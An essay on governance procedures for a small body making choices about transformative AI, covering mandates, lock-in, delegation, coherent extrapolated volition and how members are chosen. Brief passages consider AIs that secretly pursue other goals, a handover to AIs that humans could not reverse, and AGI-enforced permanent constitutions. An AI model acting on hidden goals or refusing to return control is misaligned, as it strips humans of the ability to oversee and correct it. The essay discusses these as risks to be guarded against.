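# Rules of debate, decision and legitimacy for a small group making world-shaping choices

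## What the body is and what it would decide

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If it arrives, a small group may make many of the decisions about how everyone lives with it. This group (from here on, "the body") could be a panel of advisers, a convention that drafts a charter, or the board of the project that built the system. Even if its members sincerely want the world to go well for everybody, the body needs procedures that settle who sits in it, how members debate and vote, what they publish, and who can overrule them.

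Committees and constitutional conventions have faced most of these problems before. The agenda is what would be new.

### What would be left to settle

Much of the recent writing on that agenda comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, who now works at Forethought, a research centre that studies the transition to advanced AI. He acknowledges how little anyone has worked out. Asked about a society that humans share with trillions of AI systems, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." But his Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) identifies the open questions.

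One question the body would decide is who holds power. Rulers today depend on workers and soldiers, who can withhold their labour. MacAskill argues that even a democratic country could well turn autocratic once the state no longer needs human labour for its economy or army.

Another is what rights to give digital minds, which are AI systems or uploaded human minds that may matter morally. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, since software can copy itself far faster than people reproduce. At one extreme, humans would own these beings as they own programs now. At the other, digital beings would own themselves, earn money and vote. They would soon hold almost all the votes because of their numbers, so a body that decided only who could vote would also settle much else.

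The body would also decide how to divide the resources of space. The sun gives off roughly a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it first could outgrow all the others without going to war. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use are even further away. The body would have to decide whether every person should get an equal share, and whether future or digital people count. MacAskill has no answer to these questions, but he guesses that, by default, whoever grabs the resources will keep them.

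The question of which choices should stay reversible applies to all of these. MacAskill suggests that new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. His precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements. After five years they opened talks on definitive ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

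### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can, in practice, any longer change an arrangement or a set of values. The qualifier "in practice" is needed because, as MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the central cases include rulers who could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run form before that moment and much less afterwards. On this definition, lock-in comes in degrees, and a locked-in society may still change a good deal within a narrow range.

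Why would anyone expect this, when no regime in history has managed it? Past rulers died, and their successors wanted other things. Inventions and foreign rivals upset whatever plans survived them. MacAskill's argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) might remove these sources of change. He describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent:

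1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by making every military and police machine obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted.

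It would be as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. Two rival states could bind themselves by treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

Lock-in can also happen without an initial plan for permanent control. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent control exists.

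All of this is argument rather than observation. The first step assumes that engineers can reliably give an AGI the goal they choose, which is an unsolved problem. MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly by routes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. But a body does not need to think lock-in is likely to plan for it, because mistakes that nobody can undo are so much worse.

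Procedural mistakes deserve particular care here because procedures are hard to change even without machines to enforce them. Forethought gives the example of voting. Decades of research have produced methods that seem far better than plurality rule, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, yet MacAskill knows of no major institution that has significantly adopted the findings. He attributes this to vested interests, since changing how a group decides changes who has power in it.

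A nine-member body could set the voting rights of digital minds by a vote of five to four in which one of the five had misread the motion. In an ordinary parliament, that member could admit the mistake the following week, and the house could vote again. But if the decision had already been written into a constitution that machines enforce, the mistake would be permanent. A rule requiring a second vote a month later would have delayed the decision but caught the mistake.

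### The long reflection and viatopia

People who worry about lock-in have mostly proposed waiting. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), MacAskill described what he calls the long reflection, a period safe from catastrophe in which humanity debates what future to aim for before committing itself. He pictured perhaps 10 billion people, with almost no risk of extinction and far more knowledge than we have, spending 10,000 years on the question of what is valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord took up the idea in his book *The Precipice*. In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he has humanity reach safety first and then take its time to consider which future would best realise its potential. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, lists estimates of how long the reflection would take, from Ord's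 "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years.

The same EA Forum entry records an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson. To make the world safe enough for reflection, people would first have to decide about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. This looks right, at least as a criticism of any plan to finish the safety work before starting the philosophy, because creating an authority strong enough to stop everyone from settling space for 10,000 years would already largely decide who holds power.

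MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea, which he calls "viatopia", in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* Viatopia is an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like, though he now doubts that the reflection would have to be long, since AI could do much of the thinking quickly. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final destination and has a bad record, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to rank them when many arrive at once.

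He defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", which is an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. An outcome here means the whole history of a society. The definition therefore allows for the view that a future reached by a bad process, such as a benevolent dictator's seizure of power, could never count as near-best, however pleasant it was to live in.

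What would such a society need? MacAskill starts with things that are useful whatever a society is aiming for, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He then adds conditions that help a society to steer itself:

- a wide variety of futures stays possible;
- people have the ability and the motivation to reflect on their values;
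- collective deliberation favours better arguments and ideas over time;
- decision-making processes help people to realise what they value as fully as possible;
- the structures that do all this are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

He calls the list provisional, and its items are in some tension, since structures that nobody can easily overturn also close off some futures. A bigger problem for a working body is that the list includes good deliberation as a goal but gives no rules for it. A chair could not tell from the list whether the better argument had won. A group could accept every item and still not know whether six votes out of nine are enough to act on, or whether the losing three may publish their reasons.

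### Advisory, drafting and deciding bodies

Which rules a body needs depends on what happens to its output.

An advisory body can only persuade. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider human fertilisation and embryo research. The committee's 1984 report included dissents from some of its members, and Parliament legislated in 1990. Publishing dissents need not weaken an advisory body, because its influence rests on the quality of its reasoning and its reputation for independence. Its most important rules therefore concern evidence, conflicts of interest and the honest reporting of disagreement.

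A drafting body writes a text that others must approve. The 1787 Philadelphia convention drafted the United States Constitution, which took effect only after conventions in nine states had ratified it. Drafters cannot hand over two rival versions of the same clause, so they need a way to settle disagreements. They also need to keep in mind the people who will vote on the text.

A deciding body can put its own decisions into effect. Forethought describes how one could arise without anyone founding it. Suppose AI systems begin to improve AI software by themselves, and progress is fast and sustained. The project that controls the leading system has to choose what the system obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board wherever written instructions don't settle the matter. If controlling that system amounts to controlling most of the economy, the board has become something close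 to a world government. It could hand power back, but that too would be the board's decision. Because nobody outside could reject its decisions, such a body would have to build into its own rules the checks that ratifiers provide for a drafting body.

A body's role can change while it is sitting. Congress called the Philadelphia convention only to revise the Articles of Confederation, but the delegates wrote a new constitution instead. An advisory panel effectively becomes a deciding body if its patron adopts every recommendation unread, and its members would be sensible to adopt the stricter rules before that happens.

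### Two senses of legitimacy

A body can be called legitimate in two senses. It has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, or if it gives others good reason to accept its decision. It has sociological legitimacy if the people affected believe it has that right.

A rigged election separates the two. Ada wins the most votes in a fair poll, but a clerk swaps the totals so skilfully that nobody suspects, and Ben takes office to general acceptance. Ben has sociological legitimacy and lacks the normative kind. Ada has the right to the office, and hardly anyone believes it. (The example takes for granted that winning a fair vote confers a right to govern; what could confer one on a small body that nobody elected is a much harder matter.)

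A body might win wide trust through skilful publicity even though it has no right to decide. It might also reach a sound decision through a defensible process, but people might reject the decision because they could not see how it was made. Persuasive AI makes the first problem more worrying than it used to be, because it could become easy to convince people of a body's authority.

### Why good intentions do not replace rules

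Forethought argues that the outcome may depend quite sensitively on who makes the key decisions, and that those people should be humble, cooperative and morally serious. This is a respectable case for worrying about people before procedures, but a body made up entirely of such people would still need rules.

Even good people on this body could be wrong. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Forethought notes that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found the errors obvious. Good people also make worse decisions in a hurry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagines a century of technological change squeezed into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual crisis, remarked that he and the others would probably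 have acted far more aggressively if they had had 24 hours instead of 13 days. A body that expects such time pressure has to agree on its rules beforehand.

Altruism can even push the body's members towards the worst mistake, which is locking in their values permanently. If you are confident that your values are good, leaving the future open means risking that fascists take it over, and Forethought notes that declining to lock in your values might then seem morally reckless. The more members care, the more tempting this reasoning becomes. A rule against permanent commitments restrains them even when they believe lock-in is right.

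The members would also disagree. Two people can be equally devoted to the good of all and still differ on whether a digital mind should have a vote, because they disagree about which minds count or how to weigh freedom against welfare. Goodwill may keep that argument civil, but it does not settle when the argument should end or whose view prevails.

The members could not prove their motives to outsiders, because a group that wanted power for its own sake would describe itself in the same words as a group that wanted to help. Outsiders have good reason to suspect that they are dealing with the first kind, since the people who seek great power are often not the ones anybody would choose to hold it. But outsiders can check whether the body published its reasons, kept to its own voting rule and left office on the day it had promised.

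## Whether to settle outcomes or settle how others will decide

The first promise outsiders could check is the body's mandate, the rule that sets what it may decide. Members need this rule before any other, because nobody can judge whether six votes out of nine should carry a motion without knowing what the motion could be about. The mandate also sets how far a decision reaches. The body could vote to divide the sun's energy among everyone alive, or it could decide only which assembly will make the division, and when. People who have thought about small groups and advanced AI mostly favour the second kind of mandate.

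### Leaving no fingerprints

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that some small group will have to take a drastic step to stop anyone from destroying the world with AGI, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists to do it. He thinks it would be wrong for that group to decide directly how the future goes. In his view, the group should first make the world stable enough that AGI no longer threatens to end it, then hand the question of what to do with the universe to a process that leaves room for moral growth and doesn't build in the group's own opinions. He calls this not leaving your fingerprints on the future. He thinks it would be as tragic for any modern society to fix its morals permanently as it would have been for the Romans to do so 2,000 years ago.

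He rejects doing nothing, because he thinks the world would then end. He also rejects an immediate, binding world vote on everything, because it would lock in whatever people happened to believe that year. He argues that much of the difficulty goes away if the group makes no lasting decisions until the danger is over and doesn't hurry afterwards.

Soares is optimistic partly because the serious alignment researchers he knows (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) all want to avoid imposing their own preferences on the future. This is thin evidence, because other people may end up with the power, and having it may change what they want. The emergency stage would also shape the future, because whoever makes the world safe gains power over it, as with the long reflection. A mandate based on Soares's plan would therefore have to limit the emergency powers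 at least as tightly as it describes the handover.

### Levels of delegation

A body can pass a question on more than once. Take the resources of space:

- **Level 0:** the body decides the use itself. It gives every living person an equal share, or tells a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) what to maximise.
- **Level 1:** the body picks a system that will decide and act. This could be a world assembly with ten years to deliberate and AI advisers to describe what each option would be like.
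- **Level 2:** the body picks a system that will pick the level 1 system, such as a convention to design the assembly.
- **Level 3:** the body only settles who may call the convention.

The case for going above level 0 applies even if the members are kind and generous, because at level 0 they could still make a grave mistake for everyone. Suppose someone offered them ten billion years of civilisation on Earth, with almost every life better than the best life anyone has lived so far, on condition that nobody ever uses anything outside the solar system. Most decent people would probably accept. But if good lives elsewhere matter as much as good lives here, accepting would throw away nearly all the value the future could have held.

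Delegation can fail too. If each of three handovers has an independent 90 per cent chance of going well, all three go well only 73 per cent of the time. The recipient might be a panel of badly chosen experts, or an electorate that has to vote before it has had time to learn the options. A coalition of states might give each member its own copy of the AI, which sounds fair but could start an arms race. Delegation should be judged by the final outcome, and a body that adds levels of delegation is still responsible for that outcome.

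### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) sets out an early and extreme version of the idea. He wanted the programmers of a superintelligence to have no more say over the future than anyone else, so he proposed that it do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together.

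The procedure uses a model of each living person's mind, as detailed as the prediction needs. In the simplest case, Fred has to choose between two boxes and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would then consider harder questions, such as what Fred would want after years of study, or without a hatred he wishes he didn't feel.

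The procedure outputs only the wishes on which these extrapolated people agree. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Where the predictions vary widely, the AI leaves the options open, and if they vary too widely to use at all, it shuts down safely. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that could replace itself with a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of yet, so the result would not have to be permanent rule by an AI.

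He revised part of this in the paper itself, making the weighting rules optional. If the procedure begins by requiring compromise, people who want to drop that requirement have to compromise about dropping it, and a bad rule may survive indefinitely. A human group can have the same problem if its voting rule also governs attempts to change that rule.

Yudkowsky uses two examples to explain why this would stop people fighting over the controls. In the first, Dennis says that he should own the world. Nobody else has a reason to tell the programmers to listen to him, and if his advice can't contain his own name, he can't ask for it either. In the second, al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes consider what advice they would give an atheist American in their position. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, but they could tell him to distrust his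 present opinions and to include all of humanity in the extrapolation. He could give them the same advice.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares the rivals to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would be happy with the average. They could still agree on an AI that weighs the evidence by accepted rules, especially if it hasn't given an answer yet. This is a reason for a small group to try to agree on a process early, before any side can tell whether it will win.

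The argument works only on people who think they may be wrong. The 2004 paper sets the Dennises aside before asking whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and even then Yudkowsky says he doesn't know. A person who simply wants to rule has as much reason to fight as before, and so does one who expects his values to lose once everybody knows more. Nobody knows how to build such a system either. The Arbital entry calls it far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI. The first system should carry out a limited task that ends the immediate danger, and the extrapolation should wait for the second, as in Soares's plan.

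### Why no process is neutral

Whoever chooses a process also favours some outcomes. Yudkowsky concedes the point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His procedure starts from the humans alive today and lets them vote on whether chimpanzees should count. Starting from every creature able to suffer might give a very different answer.

Small details can matter just as much. One proposal for combining moral views has them bargain in a simulated parliament, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one member dictator. A 2023 note in the Arbital entry credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting what could go wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of the members sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth this much to the other 99 per cent:

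0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is worse than nothing for the other members, so they would do better to give up all their resources in exchange for a promise that there will be no hell. One per cent of the members would then get the whole future because of the rule for what happens when talks fail.

People who favour delegation can answer that they promised only that those who set up the process would get no more weight than anyone else and that later generations could correct them. They did not promise neutrality between all possible values. This seems the right standard for judging such a body, since its members can't avoid having some influence but can avoid making it permanent. They should still say openly whom their process leaves out.

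The worry that reflection may not converge is harder to answer. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and separate at the edge. In ordinary life the theories all recommend much the same thing, but once technology makes it easy to create people, one version of utilitarianism favours creating as many happy people as possible and another favours creating none.

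Even one person's reflection might go in several directions. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that you can't forever aim to become whoever you would be under ideal conditions. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the universe with tiny mirrored machines for reasons the present Carlsmith can't follow. It is unclear whether this version has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Similarly, if a novel contained no falsehoods but turned altruists who read it into egoists, an altruist's "ideal" values would depend on whether ideal reflection includes reading it, and it's hard to see what could settle that. If Carlsmith is right, two honest assemblies that read different things could end up disagreeing permanently.

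Arbital replies that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The AI would stop anyone from killing everyone, but let people choose their own pizza toppings. Arbital adds that the universe is big enough for people to live in very different ways. This handles disagreements about how to run one's own life, but not about whether someone may own a digital mind, because leaving that choice to each owner already permits ownership.

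Choosing a process also creates a regress, because somebody has to decide how to choose it. Every such chain begins with people using a rule that they didn't get from a better one. Yudkowsky thinks the starting rule need only be good enough to improve itself. For this reason he preferred a collective decision to a separate domain for each person. A collective can later vote to split into separate domains, but after a split people may be unable to return to collective decisions. A body could end its own regress in the same way, by starting with the simplest arrangement that still lets it move to the others.

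People who fear suffering on a vast scale have a different complaint, which is that keeping every option open also keeps torture possible. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80 per cent of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He accepts that his procedure allows this, but he refuses to write in a bill of rights because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. His safeguard is a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the system off.

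That rule is too strict for a human decision-making body. A ban on creating minds in order to torture them rules out very few futures that anyone could regret losing, and his own original weighting required less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. The ban would be hard to enforce, though. Somebody would need the power to define torture for minds unlike ours and to inspect every computer that might run one, which is a great deal of power to create in order to keep options open.

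### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worries that people may never get to deliberate freely because they have to compete at the same time. Competition pushes them to hand control to whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideas spread best. Two rivals could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but the truce would have to cover economic growth as well as war, since either could use growth to get ahead.

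Christiano's alternative is to let the competition continue without Alice and Bob. Each has an AI that earns money, protects its owner and gathers influence while they think and talk at their own speed. Once they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the money and influence. This avoids having to halt the rest of the world, as Soares's plan requires, but it depends on AIs that reliably work for their owners.

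He doesn't expect the separation to be complete, because people learn from one another in the same conversations in which they manipulate one another. Bargaining also depends on timing. Alice and Bob would both gladly promise to treat the loser with respect while neither knows who will come out ahead. But if they spend ten years on the wording and Alice's AI acquires most of the world's wealth in that time, she has little reason left to sign. A body could therefore settle a few basic guarantees early and leave everything else for later.

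Competition also discourages foolish ideas, and some people worry about losing that check. Wei Dai, who has argued with Christiano about this for years, points out that the habits of reasoned debate we inherited from the Enlightenment spread largely through conquest and the fear of falling behind. Without that pressure, they might decay. Both men have estimated how much of the future's potential value humanity could lose by deliberating badly, though neither has much evidence. Dai thinks it could easily be more than half. Christiano guesses 10 per cent from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from mistakes that are harder to avoid.

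Christiano would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible, so that people who talk themselves into a bad idea can't make it permanent. He also thinks delay loses little. He estimates that each year of waiting before settling space loses about a billionth of the future's value, so a pause of 1,000 years would lose about a millionth.

### Limits a mandate can carry

A mandate can make some of this caution binding. The simplest way is to limit the body's authority to a closed list of subjects, but such lists can be interpreted broadly. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court held that this covered wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. An item such as "measures to prevent catastrophe" would allow much broader interpretations. Listing acts, such as suspending any training run above a stated size, would be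 safer than listing purposes.

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought suggests that a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would suit a period in which AI speeds up events. The drafters also have to say what happens on the expiry date. If every restriction lapses, anyone who wants to grab resources only has to block the renewal. If everything continues until replaced, the date has little effect. One solution is to end the body's powers on the date but keep its prohibitions in force until a successor has reviewed them.

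The mandate can also direct the body to prefer reversible steps. For space, Forethought proposes delaying claims of ownership, or agreeing now on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent the size of Earth's. Another suggested clause would forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. A government can revoke a launch licence but may be unable to recall a ship that has left for another star. Even steps that are legally reversible may not be reversible in practice, because a temporary grant creates owners who will fight to keep it.

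Finally, the mandate can forbid the body to decide certain matters, such as the length of its own term or the final use of distant galaxies. Such a ban is only as strong as the rule for amending it. Yudkowsky described the limit for programmers this way: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The distinction is useful, but a body that keeps rejecting proposals until it gets the one it likes is steering, so he would allow about three attempts. Choosing one outcome from three gives the chooser log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. A body with a veto could accept a similar cap on the number of vetoes.

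Under these limits, a board that had to deal with digital minds could outlaw cruelty to them immediately and give them a spokesman for ten years. It could not permanently grant or deny them the vote. An assembly with a wider membership would make that decision.

### Handing decisions to AIs

The group might leave the hard questions to AIs instead of people. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks AIs could become wiser and more virtuous than people, and quick enough to keep up with an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. He doesn't think AI advice alone would be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions that seem strange or require sacrifice. He guesses that a world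 run on a good compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steers would have less than a tenth of that.

These AIs would do more than work out what present humans want. If there are objective moral truths, they would follow them, and if there aren't, they would look for a compromise among the views people would hold after reflection. He sets six conditions:

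- strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals;
- skill at philosophy, including a willingness to hold views that no human holds;
- no wish to lock in their current values;
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons;
- enough intelligence for the decisions they receive, with most decisions passing to them only once they are vastly superior to us;
- a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company, followed by a period in which humans make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

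The main objection is that this would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds will probably be digital, so keeping power with humans would disenfranchise far more minds. Humans could keep the solar system while AIs decide about the rest. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it produces. Someone who thinks people have a right to a say in their own government will reject that claim about participation. The argument from numbers also assumes that the digital minds would be conscious.

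The handover might also be impossible to undo. He answers that leaving humans in charge can be irreversible too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions before. But people who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, whereas AIs that hold all the power will return it only if they choose to. He does want an early handover to include a legal way for humans to take back control. That would work only if the AIs obeyed the law, so it gives no protection if the first condition is false.

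One option is to let the AIs decide and give humans a veto, which Bentham's Bulldog compares to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But we know that Carlsen is better than the beginner because he wins, and ethics has no comparable test. The proposed substitute is to ask professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Yet the AIs are supposed to reach conclusions that no human has reached. If one of them concluded that we should give up half the solar system for the sake of wild animals, the philosophers would have to decide whether this was a discovery or a mistake, using the same human judgement that the AIs were meant to replace.

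## Who sits in the body and whom they speak for

Even a body that plans to leave its hardest questions to AIs needs people to decide when the AIs are ready. Someone has to settle how many people it needs, how they get their seats, and whether they speak only for themselves.

### How many members

Jon Elster, a political theorist who studies how assemblies write constitutions, argues in *The Optimal Design of a Constitution-making Process* (2008) that an assembly needs enough delegates to prevent bargaining and few enough to allow a genuine exchange of views. Bargaining here means trading votes. You support my clause on space, I support yours on digital minds, and neither of us has to listen to the arguments. In a body of nine, five members make a majority and can settle the whole agenda over dinner. In an assembly of 112, the same deal needs 57 people to keep their word. But a larger assembly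 leaves each member less time to speak. Six hours of debate gives each of nine members 40 minutes, and each of 1,200 members 18 seconds.

Four constituent assemblies show the range:

| Assembly | Members | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2011 | 25 | 4 months |
| Philadelphia, 1787 | 55 | just under 4 months |
| Norway, 1814 | 112 | about 6 weeks |
| France, 1789–91 | about 1,200 | over 2 years |

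The three smaller bodies held orderly debates. Gouverneur Morris, one of the most active delegates at Philadelphia, watched the French assembly and reported that its members spent half their time shouting. Speakers there read prepared texts in the order they had signed up, so a speech rarely answered the one before it.

Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of size. Norway hurried because of a tense international situation, and France was in the middle of a revolution. Large modern assemblies have mostly avoided the uproar by giving the detailed work to committees, but a dozen people may then do the bargaining in private. On this thin evidence, a body of between 25 and 100 members looks workable, and a nine-member board looks too small to prevent deals.

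No body small enough to work could represent the world through numbers alone. Iceland had one member for roughly every 13,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a world body would need more than 600,000 members. If 50 people are to speak for eight billion, their claim to do so depends on how they were chosen.

### Four ways to choose them

By default, the people who build the first powerful system, or who care enough to found an institute, make themselves the board. They know the technology and have usually thought about the questions for years. Although they may be independent of governments, they have often read the same books and taken money from the same funders, so they are rarely independent of one another. Like-minded groups also tend to adopt more extreme views as they talk. Outsiders have the least reason to accept such a body, because they had no part in choosing it and can't tell what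 it left out.

Appointment lets someone correct for this by deliberately picking, say, a biologist, a judge and a trade unionist. Elster wants the method of choosing delegates to produce diversity of information as well as of preferences, and a careful appointer can aim for both. The drawback is that members may owe something to whoever appointed them. In 1787, Delaware's legislature sent its delegates to Philadelphia with orders not to give up the rule of one vote per state. They obeyed, which was arguably decisive in giving every state the same number of senators regardless of population. Governments and AI companies are likely to give similar orders, probably unwritten, to the members they send. Long, non-renewable terms would help, as would splitting the appointments among institutions that distrust each other.

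Elected members have the strongest claim to acceptance, and elected assemblies have made every genuine modern constitution except France's in 1958. Voters can judge character or programme, but they can't easily judge whether a candidate understands how to verify what an AI has been built to do. Winners often have to obey a party. A world election would also need a common electoral roll and free campaigning in countries that allow neither.

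Election creates a further problem if the elected body can change who votes. In 1789 the French assembly adopted stricter tax qualifications for voters than those under which its own members had been elected, and Robespierre told them that they were undermining their own legitimacy. In India, by contrast, a limited electorate chose the provincial legislatures that picked the delegates. The delegates then gave every adult the vote, and critics asked how an elite body could create a democracy. If a body elected by humans gave digital minds the vote, it would face a similar question. India's example is fairly encouraging, since few people now think universal suffrage there was illegitimate because of who introduced it.

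Random selection, also called sortition, fills the seats by lottery. It rests on what Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the microcosm hypothesis, which holds that the opinions of a random sample can stand for those of the whole population, within a margin of error. Members don't campaign and owe their seats to nobody. Citizens' assemblies chosen this way often strike people as more legitimate than ordinary legislatures, as Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) note in *HABERMOLT*, though they are slow and expensive to convene. The members start with little expertise, so they depend on the staff who write the briefings and choose the experts. After months of study, they reach conclusions the public might reach if it had studied the issue as long, rather than the ones it holds now.

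A lottery also works badly for a very small body. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that it gets none of *n* seats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 10 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent with nine seats, 7 per cent with 25, and 0.3 per cent with 55. Organisers can reserve seats by sex, region or age, but nine seats are far too few to cover all the relevant differences.

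The methods can be combined. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, suggests in a footnote that 15 people drawn at random could choose a constitution's founders by majority vote, perhaps after several rounds in which each group picks the next. He thinks such a group may well find the morally correct answer. That is optimistic, but a more modest argument is that people who can't appoint themselves have less reason to rig the choice. An AI project's founders and their critics could each nominate candidates, and the 15 would choose from both lists after questioning every candidate in person. This would keep much of the competence that appointment provides without letting a patron choose the members. It doesn't settle whose interests those members should serve.

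### Everyone affected

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) traces the idea to Justinian's law code, which held that what touches all similarly needs the approval of all. It illustrates the principle with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This improves the weather in some countries but worsens storms in others. The harmed countries have no vote in Texas, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. A deciding body that ignored most of the world could expect similar resistance.

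The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who votes. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates the solution he first published in 2007, which is to give a vote to everyone who will probably be affected by any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda. Nearly everyone on Earth could be affected by some possible outcome of nearly every decision, so ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything.

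Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm. If people vote purely on their interests, those with no stake will vote at random and their votes will make no difference. He accepts that his argument may fail for some groups, such as expatriates who still vote in a country they have left. It would also fail for questions on the body's agenda, because people with nothing to gain or lose from the legal status of digital minds may still hold strong opinions about it.

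*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it can't then serve the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries between democratic units. For a body deciding about lock-in or the resources of space, even a narrow reading would draw no boundary, because the actual decisions could affect everybody alive now or in the future. Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake doesn't help much. Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake as the difference in value, to them, between their best and worst possible outcomes. By that measure, a young person who might live for centuries under the new arrangement would get many times the voting weight of a dying person.

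Goodin considers taking the existing group as given and asking only whether it decides democratically within itself. He rejects this because democrats would then have had no democratic reason to object when women or Aboriginal Australians lacked the vote. The same objection applies to an AI company's board whose nine members vote scrupulously among themselves.

So the principle gives everyone a claim on the body without telling it how to fill 50 seats. The principle is more useful if a claim need not mean a seat. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence by speaking at a council or through a union, and that rules can require decision-makers to review the effects on people who never speak. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. When a decision harms someone's important interests and that person had no way to influence it, somebody should investigate. A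 body could adopt a rule that, before each vote, a clerk lists the groups the motion would harm and what chance each had to object. If any entry was empty, the body would postpone the vote.

### Claiming to act for humanity

Members will be tempted to say that they represent humanity. The political theorist Michael Saward offers a useful way to treat such statements. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he argues that representation is first of all a claim that all sorts of people make and others can dispute, rather than a fact that elections produce. An MP claims to speak for her district, and a rock star can claim to speak for the hungry. In a later summary, *Making Representations*, he adds that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions.

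Much depends on who counts as the audience. Wilker notes in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation* that it could be the group the speaker claims to represent, the whole electorate, or the politicians who decide whom to listen to. A body could easily choose whichever audience liked it best. Applause at an AI governance conference would show that the attendees accepted the body's claim to represent others, but they are a tiny and unusual part of humanity.

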